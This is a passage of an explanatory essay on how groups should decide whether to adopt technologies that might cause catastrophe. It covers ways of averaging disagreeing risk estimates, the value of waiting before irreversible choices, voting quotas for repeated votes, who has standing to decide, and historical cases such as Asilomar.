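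The condition makes society ignore some wishes that everyone shares, and it can also make society ignore what its members collectively know. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the condition can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after sharing their information. In Mongin's urn example, both people initially put the probability at 10%. Because they agree, society has to accept that figure, even though their combined information makes the event certain.

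A less restrictive test is whether a single belief about the odds could make an option attractive to everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) argues that two people who bet against each other can't both be right about the odds, though two people who trade because their tastes differ can be. The duel fails this test because, for both men to want it, the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above five sixths and below one sixth. But the test only rules out bad agreements, so it doesn't help the hundred, who don't agree on what to do.

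Another approach is to choose an option only if it is better than the alternative under every reasonable belief. This works well for the duel, which has a total value of −4 whatever anyone believes about the winner. For the hundred, neither proceeding nor refraining is better under both beliefs, so the test doesn't settle the choice and the status quo remains. If the status quo allows anyone to use the technology, someone will use it.

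*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes limiting unanimity to beliefs that society considers reasonable, but someone has to decide which beliefs qualify. If the ninety could declare an estimate of 15% unreasonable, they could dismiss it without answering the argument for it. A shared list of reasonable beliefs doesn't rule out spurious unanimity either. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians consider the same set of beliefs possible and still agree for conflicting reasons. Leaving some options unranked doesn't fully escape the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends it to a broad class of preferences that allow this.

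The group can avoid a stalemate by giving extra weight to the worst credible estimate. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that keeps a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members' beliefs, so it is no more uncertain than their disagreement warrants. The hundred would refrain if they judged the technology by the worst probability in such a set, 15%. They would also refrain if they gave that estimate a weight of just 7% and the low estimate 93%.

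Acting on the worst credible estimate protects against a danger that most people have missed, but it gives great power to the most worried person. If the group refrains whenever that estimate exceeds 1%, a single estimate just above 1% would outweigh 99 estimates of zero. Like a veto, the rule would block more safe technologies as the group grew. It also gives less guidance when refraining is dangerous too. If a technology might cause one pandemic but prevent another, there is a worst credible estimate for using it and another for refraining.

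### Different averages, opposite decisions

Once a group has decided whose estimates to include, it has to choose a formula for combining them. The most familiar is the arithmetic mean, the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. Many forecasters prefer to convert each probability *p* into log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), then average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. The group could also use the median, the middle estimate when all are listed in order.

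| Method | Combined probability | Value of going ahead | Decision | Members at 15% needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05% | +0.95 | proceed | 50 |
| Average log-odds | 0.09% | +0.91 | proceed | 52 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.5% | −0.5 | refrain | 7 |
| Highest estimate | 15% | −14 | refrain | 1 |

The arithmetic mean and the log-odds average combine the same hundred estimates on different scales. In percentage points, 15% is far above the break-even probability of 1%, while 0.05% is only slightly below it. In log-odds, 0.05% is about as far below 1% as 17% is above it, so the ninety low estimates easily outweigh the ten high ones.

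The choice of formula matters much less when estimates are close together. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, combined four estimates of the chance of a third world war (10%, 10%, 12% and 40%) by taking their geometric mean, which is close to averaging log-odds when probabilities are small. The result was 15%, while the arithmetic mean would have been 18%. But the final medians in the study of AI sceptics and concerned experts were much further apart, at 0.12% and 20%. If the two count equally, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the log-odds average is 1.7%, so a group with a break-even probability of 5% would make opposite decisions depending on the formula.

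The arithmetic mean has a simple justification. Suppose that one of the hundred has the right estimate and nobody can tell who. Then there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 15%, so the overall risk is 1.5%. A group that acted on 0.09% would be treating a one-in-ten chance of a serious danger as almost nothing.

But the mean is easy to manipulate. If 99 people put the risk at 0.05%, one person could stop the technology by claiming that it was 96%. An honest but wildly mistaken estimate would have the same effect. The median resists both, but a group that uses it will also ignore a warning from any minority, however well informed. With the log-odds average, a single person who says the risk is exactly zero brings the group's estimate to zero, unless someone else claims to be certain of disaster.

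Theorists also disagree about how a group's estimate should change when the group learns something. Suppose a test gives a warning that is ten times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. If the hundred average their estimates arithmetically before updating, the risk rises from 1.5% to 13.6%. If each person updates first, the low estimates rise to 0.5% and the high ones to 64%, and the new mean is only 6.8%. Averaging log-odds gives 0.9% in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under mild conditions, a group can both choose and update rationally only if it combines beliefs geometrically, which means averaging log-odds when there are two possible outcomes.

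A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the order of averaging and updating ought to matter. The pessimists thought a warning was more likely than the optimists did, so their view deserves more weight once one arrives. Updating the group's mean raises the ten pessimists' combined weight from 10% to about 21%. Averaging again with equal weights ignores the fact that they predicted the warning better.

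The better formula therefore depends partly on why people disagree. If they all use the same method and make random errors, the log-odds average or the median keeps a few large errors from determining the result. If they hold rival views of how the world works, and any of them could be right, the arithmetic mean is a better estimate of the danger. The disagreement in the study of AI sceptics and concerned experts looks more like the second case, and other disputes about unprecedented catastrophes may too. Equal weights are still an assumption, because the ten might be much more or much less likely to be right than the ninety. If some people know something the others don't, as in Mongin's urn, sharing that information would be better than any average.

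Once members know the estimates, each side has a reason to favour the formula that suits it. The group could avoid this by choosing the formula in advance, but even a unanimous choice might be spurious. Nakada and colleagues describe people who vote on whether to require a two-thirds majority for an amendment. Supporters and opponents of the amendment both back the rule, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. The hundred could likewise all choose the arithmetic mean, the optimists because they expected hardly any high estimates and the pessimists because they expected many.

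## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

The hundred decision-makers have so far chosen between going ahead and refraining, but they could also wait until they know more. If they refrain this year, they can still go ahead next year, whereas they cannot undo a catastrophe, whatever they learn afterwards. They may therefore have good reason to wait even when going ahead looks better than giving up the technology permanently.

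### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can go wrong when a choice is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's example was a natural area that someone wants to develop. If the owners preserve the land, they can still develop it later, but they can't restore a wilderness once they have developed it. An analyst who compares only the average value of each choice treats both as equally final, and so leaves out option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more.

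Suppose that waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the hundred's technology is safe, but would cut its benefit from 1 to 0.9. The loss from a catastrophe is still 99. A group that waits will use the technology only if it turns out to be safe, so it expects (1 − *p*) × 0.9. Going ahead now is worth 1 − 100*p*, as before. Waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × 0.9 > 1 − 100*p*, or *p* > 0.1/99.1,

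which is about 0.1%. This is a tenth of the earlier break-even probability of 1%, because going ahead now gains only the 0.1 that a delay would cost, not the whole benefit.

| Probability of catastrophe | Go ahead now | Give up for good | Wait a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +0.95 | 0 | +0.90 | go ahead |
| 0.5% | +0.50 | 0 | +0.90 | wait |
| 2% | −1 | 0 | +0.88 | wait |
| 10% | −9 | 0 | +0.81 | wait |

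Waiting also makes disagreement about the odds less harmful. In the case where ninety people put the risk at 0.05% and ten put it at 15%, each of the ninety expects to lose only 0.05 from a year's wait, while the ten expect to gain about 0.77. The two sides can accept a delay without agreeing on the danger, as long as they agree that the delay will settle the matter.

### When waiting does not pay

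A year of waiting rarely settles anything for certain. Suppose instead that it allows a test that never gives a false alarm but catches only half of all dangerous technologies. Waiting is then the best choice only if the risk is between about 0.2% and 1.8%. The group should go ahead at once if the risk is lower, and give up if it is higher, because the risk would then be too high even if the technology passed the test. Waiting is never the best choice if the test catches less than a tenth of dangerous technologies.

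The value of waiting therefore depends on where the information comes from. The measurements that made atmospheric ignition look even less likely came from an accelerator in the 1950s, so physicists could have made them without exploding a bomb. If people can learn about a danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

Delay can also be dangerous. If each year without the technology carried a 0.1% chance of an equally bad catastrophe that the technology would prevent, the threshold for waiting would roughly double, to 0.2%. If that chance were 1%, the threshold would rise to about 1.1%.

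Nick Bostrom applies this argument to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die and a successful superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average and would have 400 if the technology worked. Developing it would then increase their expected years of life as long as the risk of immediate death was below 90%.

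The same reasoning lets us estimate the harm from delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, a year's delay would have to lower it by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. Rapid progress on safety could lower the risk that quickly for a while, but probably not for decades. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to build the system, then pausing briefly before full use, when there is a real system to study. But he counts only the interests of people already alive. Anyone who also counts the loss of later generations should accept a much longer delay.

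Waiting also loses its advantage if refusal becomes permanent. A ban may be hard to repeal, or the specialists may retire without passing on their skills. If the group expects never to reconsider, it faces the original choice again, with a break-even probability of 1%.

Some risky technologies can be introduced gradually instead of being banned or adopted everywhere at once. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not stop using it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology looks, so the best policy is to introduce it slowly and then speed up. If a more powerful version would do more damage, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all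 the harm they might cause. Gradual adoption works in the model because a disaster does less damage when fewer industries use the technology, so it would not help if a single use could ignite the atmosphere.

### Voters who expect a second vote

The option to wait can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can hurt a group, because its members may not trust the decision the group will make later. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that votes on a project and, if it refuses, votes again in a second period. Approval is final. In each period the project costs everyone the same amount, between 0 and 1, and is worth 1 to those who benefit. Each person has an even chance of benefiting in each period and knows only whether she would benefit in the current one.

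Suppose the project costs 0.8, so it does more harm than good on average. Someone who would benefit now gains 0.2 in the first period and expects to lose 0.3 in the second, a total of −0.1. But if the project fails now and a simple majority decides later, a large group will approve it about half the time, so waiting is worth −0.15 to her. She votes for a project she expects to harm her because she fears getting it later anyway, without the immediate gain. Under a two-thirds rule, a large group would almost never approve it later, so she can safely vote against it now.

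A higher quota has the opposite effect on good projects. Suppose the cost is 0.24. If the project passes now, a voter who does not benefit in the first period loses 0.24 then but expects to gain 0.26 in the second. Under simple majority he votes to wait, because he has a good chance of getting the project later without the first-period loss. Under a two-thirds rule he probably won't get a second chance, so he votes for it now. Raising the quota can therefore make voters less cautious, and a project that would have failed under simple majority can pass under a supermajority rule.

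Messner and Polborn find that if all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best quota for a large group is between about 64% and two thirds. Simple majority is best when the group can vote only once, but when the group can postpone, it is worse than any higher quota, including unanimity. Yet in any group of more than five, people do better on average with a single now-or-never majority vote than with the option to postpone, even if they choose the best quota. The high quota that keeps bad projects out also blocks many that a simple majority would have been right to approve.

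The group can fix this by using a lower quota in the first vote than in the second. Someone would then have to decide whether a proposal was new, since supporters could rename an old one to qualify for the lower quota. Even when the group can sometimes cancel an approved project in the second period by the same quota, the best quota stays between about 64% and 75%, well above a simple majority.

These percentages don't apply directly to catastrophic technologies, because the voters in the model learn how a project affects them personally, whereas the hundred want to know about a danger they all share. But the fear of a later vote still applies. Someone who thinks approval is inevitable has little reason to hold out for more evidence.

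### Four rules for a choice that can be made only once

Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, ask whether a simple majority on one day should be enough for a decision so hard to reverse. In their model, a large population votes repeatedly until it chooses to leave, and that choice is final. In each period, staying is worth 0.5 to everyone, while leaving is worth 1 to those it currently favours and 0 to the rest. The share it favours changes at random between periods, and nobody knows which side they will be on later.

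If people could reverse either choice, the best policy would be to follow the current majority. Because leaving is final, it should require a larger majority, and more so the more people value the future. If the share who benefit from leaving is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the best required majority is 59% when people value each period half as much as the one before, and 82% when they value it 95% as much.

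When leaving is usually harmful, simple majority rule can produce a result that nobody wants. In one of the paper's examples, leaving favours 43% of people on average. If people value each period 95% as much as the one before, staying forever is worth 10 to everyone, while leaving now is worth only about 9.1 even to those it currently favours. Everyone would therefore vote to stay if they expected others to keep doing so. But if they expect others to vote for whatever suits them at the time, staying for now is worth only about 9.0, because the country will probably leave soon anyway. Those who would gain from leaving now then vote to leave, which makes the expectation come true. A quota above about 66% would prevent this by making an early exit less likely, which would give people a reason to vote to stay.

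After the Brexit referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that Britain should have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons. Moldovanu and Rosar analyse a simpler version in which leaving needs a majority in two consecutive periods. The first vote brings no immediate gain because it only allows a second one, so voters think only about the future. If everyone is better off staying forever, they never start the process, whatever majority is required. But when leaving is sometimes right, the rule causes unnecessary delay, and requiring supermajorities in both votes makes it longer.

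Their last rule lets either side win for good if it reaches a set share of the vote, such as 60%, and otherwise requires another vote. Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave, suggested something similar before the referendum when he said that a 52% to 48% result for staying would be "unfinished business" but that two thirds to one third would end the matter. If staying can become permanent, voters need not assume that the country will leave sooner or later. The rule therefore prevents the rush to leave, if people care enough about the future.

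| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | treats both options alike | ignores option value and can cause a rush |
| Supermajority to leave | allows for option value | the right quota depends on how opinion varies |
| Two consecutive majorities | prevent a rush at any quota | delay changes that would be good |
| Required margin for either option | prevents a rush if the future matters enough | can make refusal permanent |

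Setting the quota too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. A revised version of *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) shows that the loss from too low a quota can grow without limit as people care more about the future. The loss from too high a quota stays small when leaving is usually beneficial, because even people who would initially lose by leaving start voting to leave once they expect a long wait. Requiring a margin for both options removes much of this difference.

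For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, permanent refusal is a more serious drawback than the model implies, because the group gives up the chance to learn that the technology is safe. After a large vote against the technology, the group could instead refuse it for a fixed period, such as ten years. That would weaken the expectation that approval will come soon without ruling it out forever.

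### When groups learn too little

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy and a risky one that it can abandon at any time. The risky policy is good for some members and bad for others, and members can learn how it affects them only while the group is trying it. Those who benefit find out at random times, while the rest gradually lose hope of benefiting.

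Members who are still unsure face two dangers that a person deciding alone would not. If most of the others turn out to benefit, they can keep the policy in place and trap those who lose from it. If someone discovers that she benefits, the others may abandon the policy before she can enjoy it. Both dangers make a trial less attractive, so a majority stops sooner than would be best for the group.

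In one of Strulovici's numerical examples, the safe policy yields 1, and the risky one yields an average of 10 for those who benefit and nothing for the rest. Someone deciding alone would keep trying the risky policy until her chance of benefiting fell to 1%, but in a very large group, unsure members would want to stop at about 10%, when the risky policy's immediate average yield no longer exceeds the safe policy's. They see almost no value in learning because no single member can do much with what she learns.

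Strulovici shows that a quota that rises over time can correct this. At first a few supporters are enough to keep the trial going, but later more are needed, because a policy worth keeping should have produced more winners by then. The group has to fix the schedule at the start. If members can set only the length of the next trial and the quota for the vote that follows it, those who are still unsure will ignore the interests of those who already know they benefit.

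Strulovici also considers a version closer to technological risk, in which the risky policy seems fine until it causes some members sudden losses. Each year without a loss makes the unsure members more confident. They may continue the policy for too long because they ignore the members who have already suffered, or they may never start it because they fear suffering losses themselves. In both versions, the group survives its mistakes and can stop the trial. The case for more experimentation therefore applies to trials that can't cause the catastrophe themselves, such as laboratory measurements or tests on a harmless version of the technology.

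Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a simplified version on 96 students in groups of three. A safe project paid each member 350 tokens. A risky project paid 500 to members it suited and 50 to the others, and each member had an even chance of being suited. In each of two rounds of news, a suited member had a 50% chance of learning that the project suited them, and everyone could see who had received this news. Groups in one treatment voted before, between and after the two rounds, while groups in the other skipped the middle vote.

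In theory, the middle vote should do harm when exactly one member has received good news. Each of the other two has a one-in-six chance of receiving it in the next round. If she receives it, she gains 150 tokens. If only the other member receives it, a majority will impose the risky project on her, and she expects to lose 210. Each of the two therefore expects to lose about 4 tokens by continuing, so both vote to stop. But the first member expects to gain about 46, which outweighs their combined loss, so the group would be better off continuing.

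The students stopped in this situation only 33% of the time. Groups with the middle vote earned an average of 3 tokens less than the safe project would have paid them, while groups without it earned 14 less. Many students who had received no good news voted for the risky project anyway. When only one member had good news, groups without the middle vote chose the risky project 36% of the time, compared with 22% for groups with it. The middle vote gave groups another chance to abandon a bad project, but it also made them abandon more good ones.

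Practice helped, but it didn't reverse the result. In the last five rounds, groups with the middle vote earned 8 tokens more than the safe project would have paid, and those without it earned 1 token less. Freer and colleagues suggest that repeated voting can correct for too much optimism. This supports giving a group several chances to stop a risky project, but not giving supporters several chances to start one, because they need to succeed only once.

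### Refusal can be reopened, approval cannot

Suppose that the hundred refuse the technology this year and vote again every year. Estimates change, new members join and supporters try again. If a dangerous technology has a 5% chance of winning approval each year, independently of earlier votes, the chance that it wins at least once in 20 years is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If a group votes every year on a technology and approval cannot be undone, the most favourable vote determines the outcome. This is similar to the unilateralist's curse, but with repeated votes over the years instead of decisions by separate actors. To keep the total risk of wrongful approval at 5% over 20 years, the group would have to reduce the risk to about 0.26% a year.

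A quota that seems safe for one vote may therefore be too low for a series of votes. The table shows this for the panel of eleven experts who each judge correctly 70% of the time, assuming they make new, independent judgements each year.

| Votes needed, out of 11 | Dangerous technology approved in a single vote | Approved at least once in 20 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 7 | 2.2% | 35% |
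| 8 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.06% | 1% |

Repeated votes also reduce the harm done by a high quota. When nine votes are needed, a safe technology has only a 31% chance of approval in a single vote, but an 85% chance of winning at least one of five. A mistaken refusal then causes a delay instead of a permanent loss. But real experts won't start afresh each year. If the same people look at the same evidence, they will mostly repeat their earlier mistakes, so the chances of approving a safe technology and a dangerous one will both rise more slowly.

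If the judgements are independent, the group should count the old votes along with the new ones, because the old votes are still evidence. Suppose the panel rejects a technology by seven votes to four and approves it a year later by nine to two. The second vote meets the quota on its own, but the combined count is thirteen to nine in favour, which puts the odds of safety at about 30 to 1, short of the 99 to 1 that the group needs. Earlier votes should count for less only if something has changed, such as the design of the technology or the quality of the evidence.

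Requiring two approvals in a row would reduce the danger considerably. If each annual vote has a 5% chance of wrongful approval, the chance of two wrongful approvals in a row within 20 years is about 4%, compared with 64% for at least one. The requirement would also delay safe technologies. A safe technology with a 70% chance of approval each year would need about 3.5 votes on average to win two approvals in a row, instead of 1.4 to win one. A second vote adds little protection if it relies on the same safety report as the first, so the interval between the votes should be long enough for someone to collect new data.

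The group could also vote less often. With one vote every five years, the chance of wrongful approval over 20 years falls to about 19%. But a safe technology that narrowly fails would then have to wait five years for the next vote. If its benefit shrank by 0.1 each year, half of it would be gone by then. Allowing a new vote only when there is new evidence would avoid this fixed wait, but someone would have to judge what counts as new, and that person could block a good proposal or let supporters bring back a bad one.

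The group could also grant permission that expires after a few years unless members vote to renew it, so that supporters also have to keep winning votes. This works for a technology that does its damage slowly and that people can safely stop using. It works less well for cooling the planet with particles, because by the time the permission expired, the sudden warming from stopping might be more dangerous than continuing.

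## Who is entitled to decide for everyone?

The rules so far apply to a fixed group of a hundred decision-makers, but the choice of who votes can determine the outcome. Suppose that three laboratories could each use a technology that might kill everyone. Two of them think it is worth the risk and the third does not. If they follow the principle of conformity and hold a simple majority vote among themselves, the technology goes ahead by two votes to one. If the millions of people who share the danger can also vote under the same rule, and most of them object, it does not go ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind.

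### Five possible electorates

The laboratories developing the technology know it well, and nothing happens unless one of them acts. But their views are a biased sample, because people who think a technology should never be used rarely spend years developing it. The people exposed to the danger have a claim because they would be harmed. Outside experts may judge the odds best. States can enforce a decision and at least claim to speak for their citizens. Future people may have the most to lose, but they can't take part in the decision.

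*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) uses "standing" to mean the right to have one's views counted, borrowing the term from the legal right to bring a case to court. A vote can't settle who has standing, because someone first has to decide who takes part in that vote. For example, American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Political theorists call this question the boundary problem, and a common answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, since nearly any decision might affect nearly anyone. That is awkward for a town's parking rules, but it suits a risk that everyone shares. Refusing a technology also affects people, so the principle favours caution less than it may seem to. If the technology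 might cure a disease, patients everywhere have as good a claim to vote as the people who fear it.

Some of those affected can't vote. By Baum's figures, about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, though their parents usually look after their interests. Future generations have no such protection, because people tend to care less about events the further away they are. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations but can only advise public bodies.

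Counting future people changes some decisions more than others. If both the benefit and the loss grow in proportion to the number of people, the break-even probability stays at 1%. But later generations lose little if a technology arrives a year late and everything if it ends humanity. In the earlier example, the loss from waiting a year was 0.1, and waiting was worthwhile if the risk was above about 0.1%. If nine later generations would each lose as much as the present one in a catastrophe, and nothing from the delay, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.01%.

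Not everyone accepts that people who never exist have lost anything. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Someone who agrees with her would go back to the higher threshold. The present generation therefore has to decide how much future people count, even if it appoints someone to represent them.

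### When is it right to impose a risk?

Even if everyone alive could vote, it is not obvious that a majority could rightly expose the minority to a chance of death. One view gives each person a right to refuse any risk that others create, but if everyone used this right, nobody could do anything, since even driving a car or lighting a stove puts other people at some risk. The right can also contradict itself. One person could forbid a technology because it might kill her, and another could forbid the ban because he might die without the technology.

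The opposite view is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Under this view, the ten owners could not go ahead with the earlier project, in which each expected an extra profit of 3 at a 2% risk, because the other ninety people would lose more than the owners gained. If the extra profit were 30 each, the owners would together gain 284 and could go ahead without compensating the ninety.

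In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a middle position, in which everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to travel. The owners' project fails this test at either level of profit, because the ninety bear the danger for the owners' benefit.

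Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the risk. They compare complaints one at a time and don't add them up. They disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a vaccine spares each of a million children a week of fever but kills one of them at random. Beforehand, each child exchanges a week of fever for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which many parents would accept. Afterwards, one child has died, and no other child has a complaint nearly as serious.

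The table applies these views to three versions of the example. In the first, everyone shares the benefit equally and the risk is 0.5%, so each person's expected gain is 0.5.

| View | Equal benefit, 0.5% risk | Owners gain 3 extra, 2% risk | Owners gain 30 extra, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may refuse | forbidden if one person objects | forbidden | forbidden |
| Greatest total benefit | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
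| Hansson | allowed if the system is fair | forbidden | forbidden |
| Contractualist, by prospects | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Contractualist, by outcomes | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The fourth row is surprising. With an extra profit of 3, each owner would lose about 1.9 under a ban, while each of the others would lose only 1 under permission. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so they would favor the owners' larger complaints, even though there are only ten owners. A contractualist could avoid this by allowing people to object to being a stake in someone else's bet, whatever their expected loss.

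Extinction makes all of these views harder to apply. After an ordinary accident, survivors can compensate the victims' families and change the rules. Hansson's system also depends on survivors, because it relies on people who lose from one risk being able to gain from another. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so the owners would have to pay people in advance. If the extra profit were 30, they could easily afford to give each of the ninety the slightly more than 1 needed to make up for the expected loss. But they can't pay people who have not been born, and some people would not accept a risk of everyone's death for any sum.

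Hansson's test also leaves open who judges whether a risk is to someone's advantage. If ninety people put the danger at 0.05% and ten put it at 15%, the technology benefits the ten by the majority's estimate but harms them by their own. Judging by outcomes avoids this problem, but it rules out every technology that could cause extinction, even one that would prevent a more likely extinction from another cause.

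### Is research a private matter?

The minority might reply that the others have no right to vote on their research. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a very limited respect for private choices can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer whatever everyone prefers. In his example, a prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

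Suppose a prude and a lewd man may each decide whether to read a book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank nobody reading it above the prude reading it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must rank the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than another, so society has no best choice. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such cycles if it respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

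The same cycle can arise with a dangerous experiment. A cautious scientist might want nobody to do it, but would rather do it herself than leave it to a reckless colleague. The colleague might want her to do it, because people would trust her results, but would do it himself if she refused. If both have a right to decide for themselves, the group has no best choice.

A book mainly affects its reader, whereas the experiment could kill people who had nothing to do with it. The group can deny the scientists a right to do the experiment and still respect private choices, which removes the cycle. Stopping them from thinking about the experiment or doing harmless preliminary work would be harder to justify. Some of the biologists who have called for limits on their own field make a similar distinction. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*,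 they describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research but make an exception for one line of work that they believe could endanger everyone.

### Experts or the public?

Cremer and Kemp think that too few people decide which risks humanity should take. They note that most researchers who study human extinction work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that wealthy donors fund much of the field. They also argue that these researchers' values influence what look like factual judgements. Under Nick Bostrom's influential definition, for example, a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology is an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years. An expert who used this definition might tell the hundred that giving up a technology permanently would be a catastrophe.

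They give three reasons for more democracy. Humanity's future belongs to everyone, groups with diverse ways of thinking can make better judgements than experts who think alike, and voters are unlikely to accept extreme measures that could kill them. For the last point, they cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Yet one person, the American president, can order a nuclear attack. They also acknowledge that many people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

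In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is the best protection against extinction. A single vote rarely changes an election, so voters have little reason to study complicated issues or question their own side's beliefs. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with quick, visible benefits, and later generations can't vote them out for leaving dangers behind. Porter and Gibbons claim only that nobody knows which system would minimize the risk, so they want societies to be free to experiment, for example by giving more power to informed voters or choosing legislators by lottery, as long as people keep their other basic freedoms.

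Defenders of democracy reply that many poorly informed voters can still reach a good decision together. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this if each voter is right more than half the time, and voters can take cues from people who know more. Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters meet this standard on existential risks, and point out that the best option is often not on the ballot. Existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than other countries, but an untried system might do better.

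This criticism applies best to long-term preparation, such as watching for asteroids that may not arrive for a million years. It applies less well to a vote on a technology that could soon kill the voters, because they are deciding on it directly and have good reason to care. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can compare how well political systems prevent extinction by waiting for one to fail. Experiments with political systems can test only whether a system handles other complicated, long-term problems well.

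The decision could be split between experts, who are better placed to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and everyone exposed to it, who are better placed to decide how bad it would be compared with the benefit. If the public thinks a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as the benefit is good, instead of 99 times, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%. The panel of eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time should then require ten votes instead of nine, because a nine-to-two vote still leaves a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. The public can make this choice without knowing any physics or biology. But experts still have to explain what the catastrophe would be like, so their values may affect the result.

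Citizens chosen by lottery could answer some of the objections on both sides. They would have time to hear from experts and would not have to win an election. In 2021, organizers chose a hundred people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change, though its conclusions were not binding. If 60% of the world opposed a technology, a truly random hundred would contain a majority against it about 97% of the time. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to review policies on extinction risks, and Porter and Gibbons include government by lottery among the systems worth trying.

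### How many votes should a country have?

If states vote on behalf of their citizens, they have to decide how many votes each state gets. Equal votes treat states alike but give a citizen of a small country far more influence than a citizen of a large one. Votes in proportion to population, as in Weitzman's imagined world assembly, can let a few large countries outvote all the others.

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in which each country's voting power is proportional to the square root of its population. If *N* people in a country each vote either way at random, the chance that one person's vote decides the country's position is about 0.8/√*N*. A citizen of a country nine times as large is therefore a third as likely to decide its position, so that country needs three times the voting power to give each citizen the same influence.

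Imagine a world with two countries of 900 million people, four of 100 million and ten of 25 million. If votes are proportional to the square root of population, the largest countries get 30 votes each, the middle ones 10 and the smallest 5. The table shows the share of votes two coalitions would have.

| Voting rule | Two largest countries and two of the middle ones | Ten smallest countries |
|---|---|---|
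| One vote per country | 25% | 63% |
| Votes by population | 82% | 10% |
| Square root of population | 53% | 33% |

If each country had one vote, the ten smallest countries could approve a technology by simple majority, although together they have only a tenth of the people. The other coalition could approve it by simple majority under either of the other two rules. If approval required two thirds of the votes, that coalition would succeed only if votes were allocated by population.

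Penrose's argument assumes that people in a country make up their minds independently. If opinion instead moves together across a country, a citizen of the larger country has about a ninth of the influence rather than a third, and voting power should be proportional to population. A country's power can also differ from its share of the votes, since a country with 51% of the votes wins every simple majority vote. Under any formula, citizens have no say if their government ignores them.

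### Asilomar

In several cases, scientists have made a choice for everyone by deciding whether to limit their own research. The best-known case is the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, which ended with the Asilomar conference the following year. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram 2023), the attendees were about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of non-practising lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists who were effectively under embargo. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, two of the issues that mattered most to people outside the field.

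As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, even though nobody had shown that the research had caused harm. The conference replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and these became the basis for regulation in the United States and elsewhere. The organizers may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules from outside.

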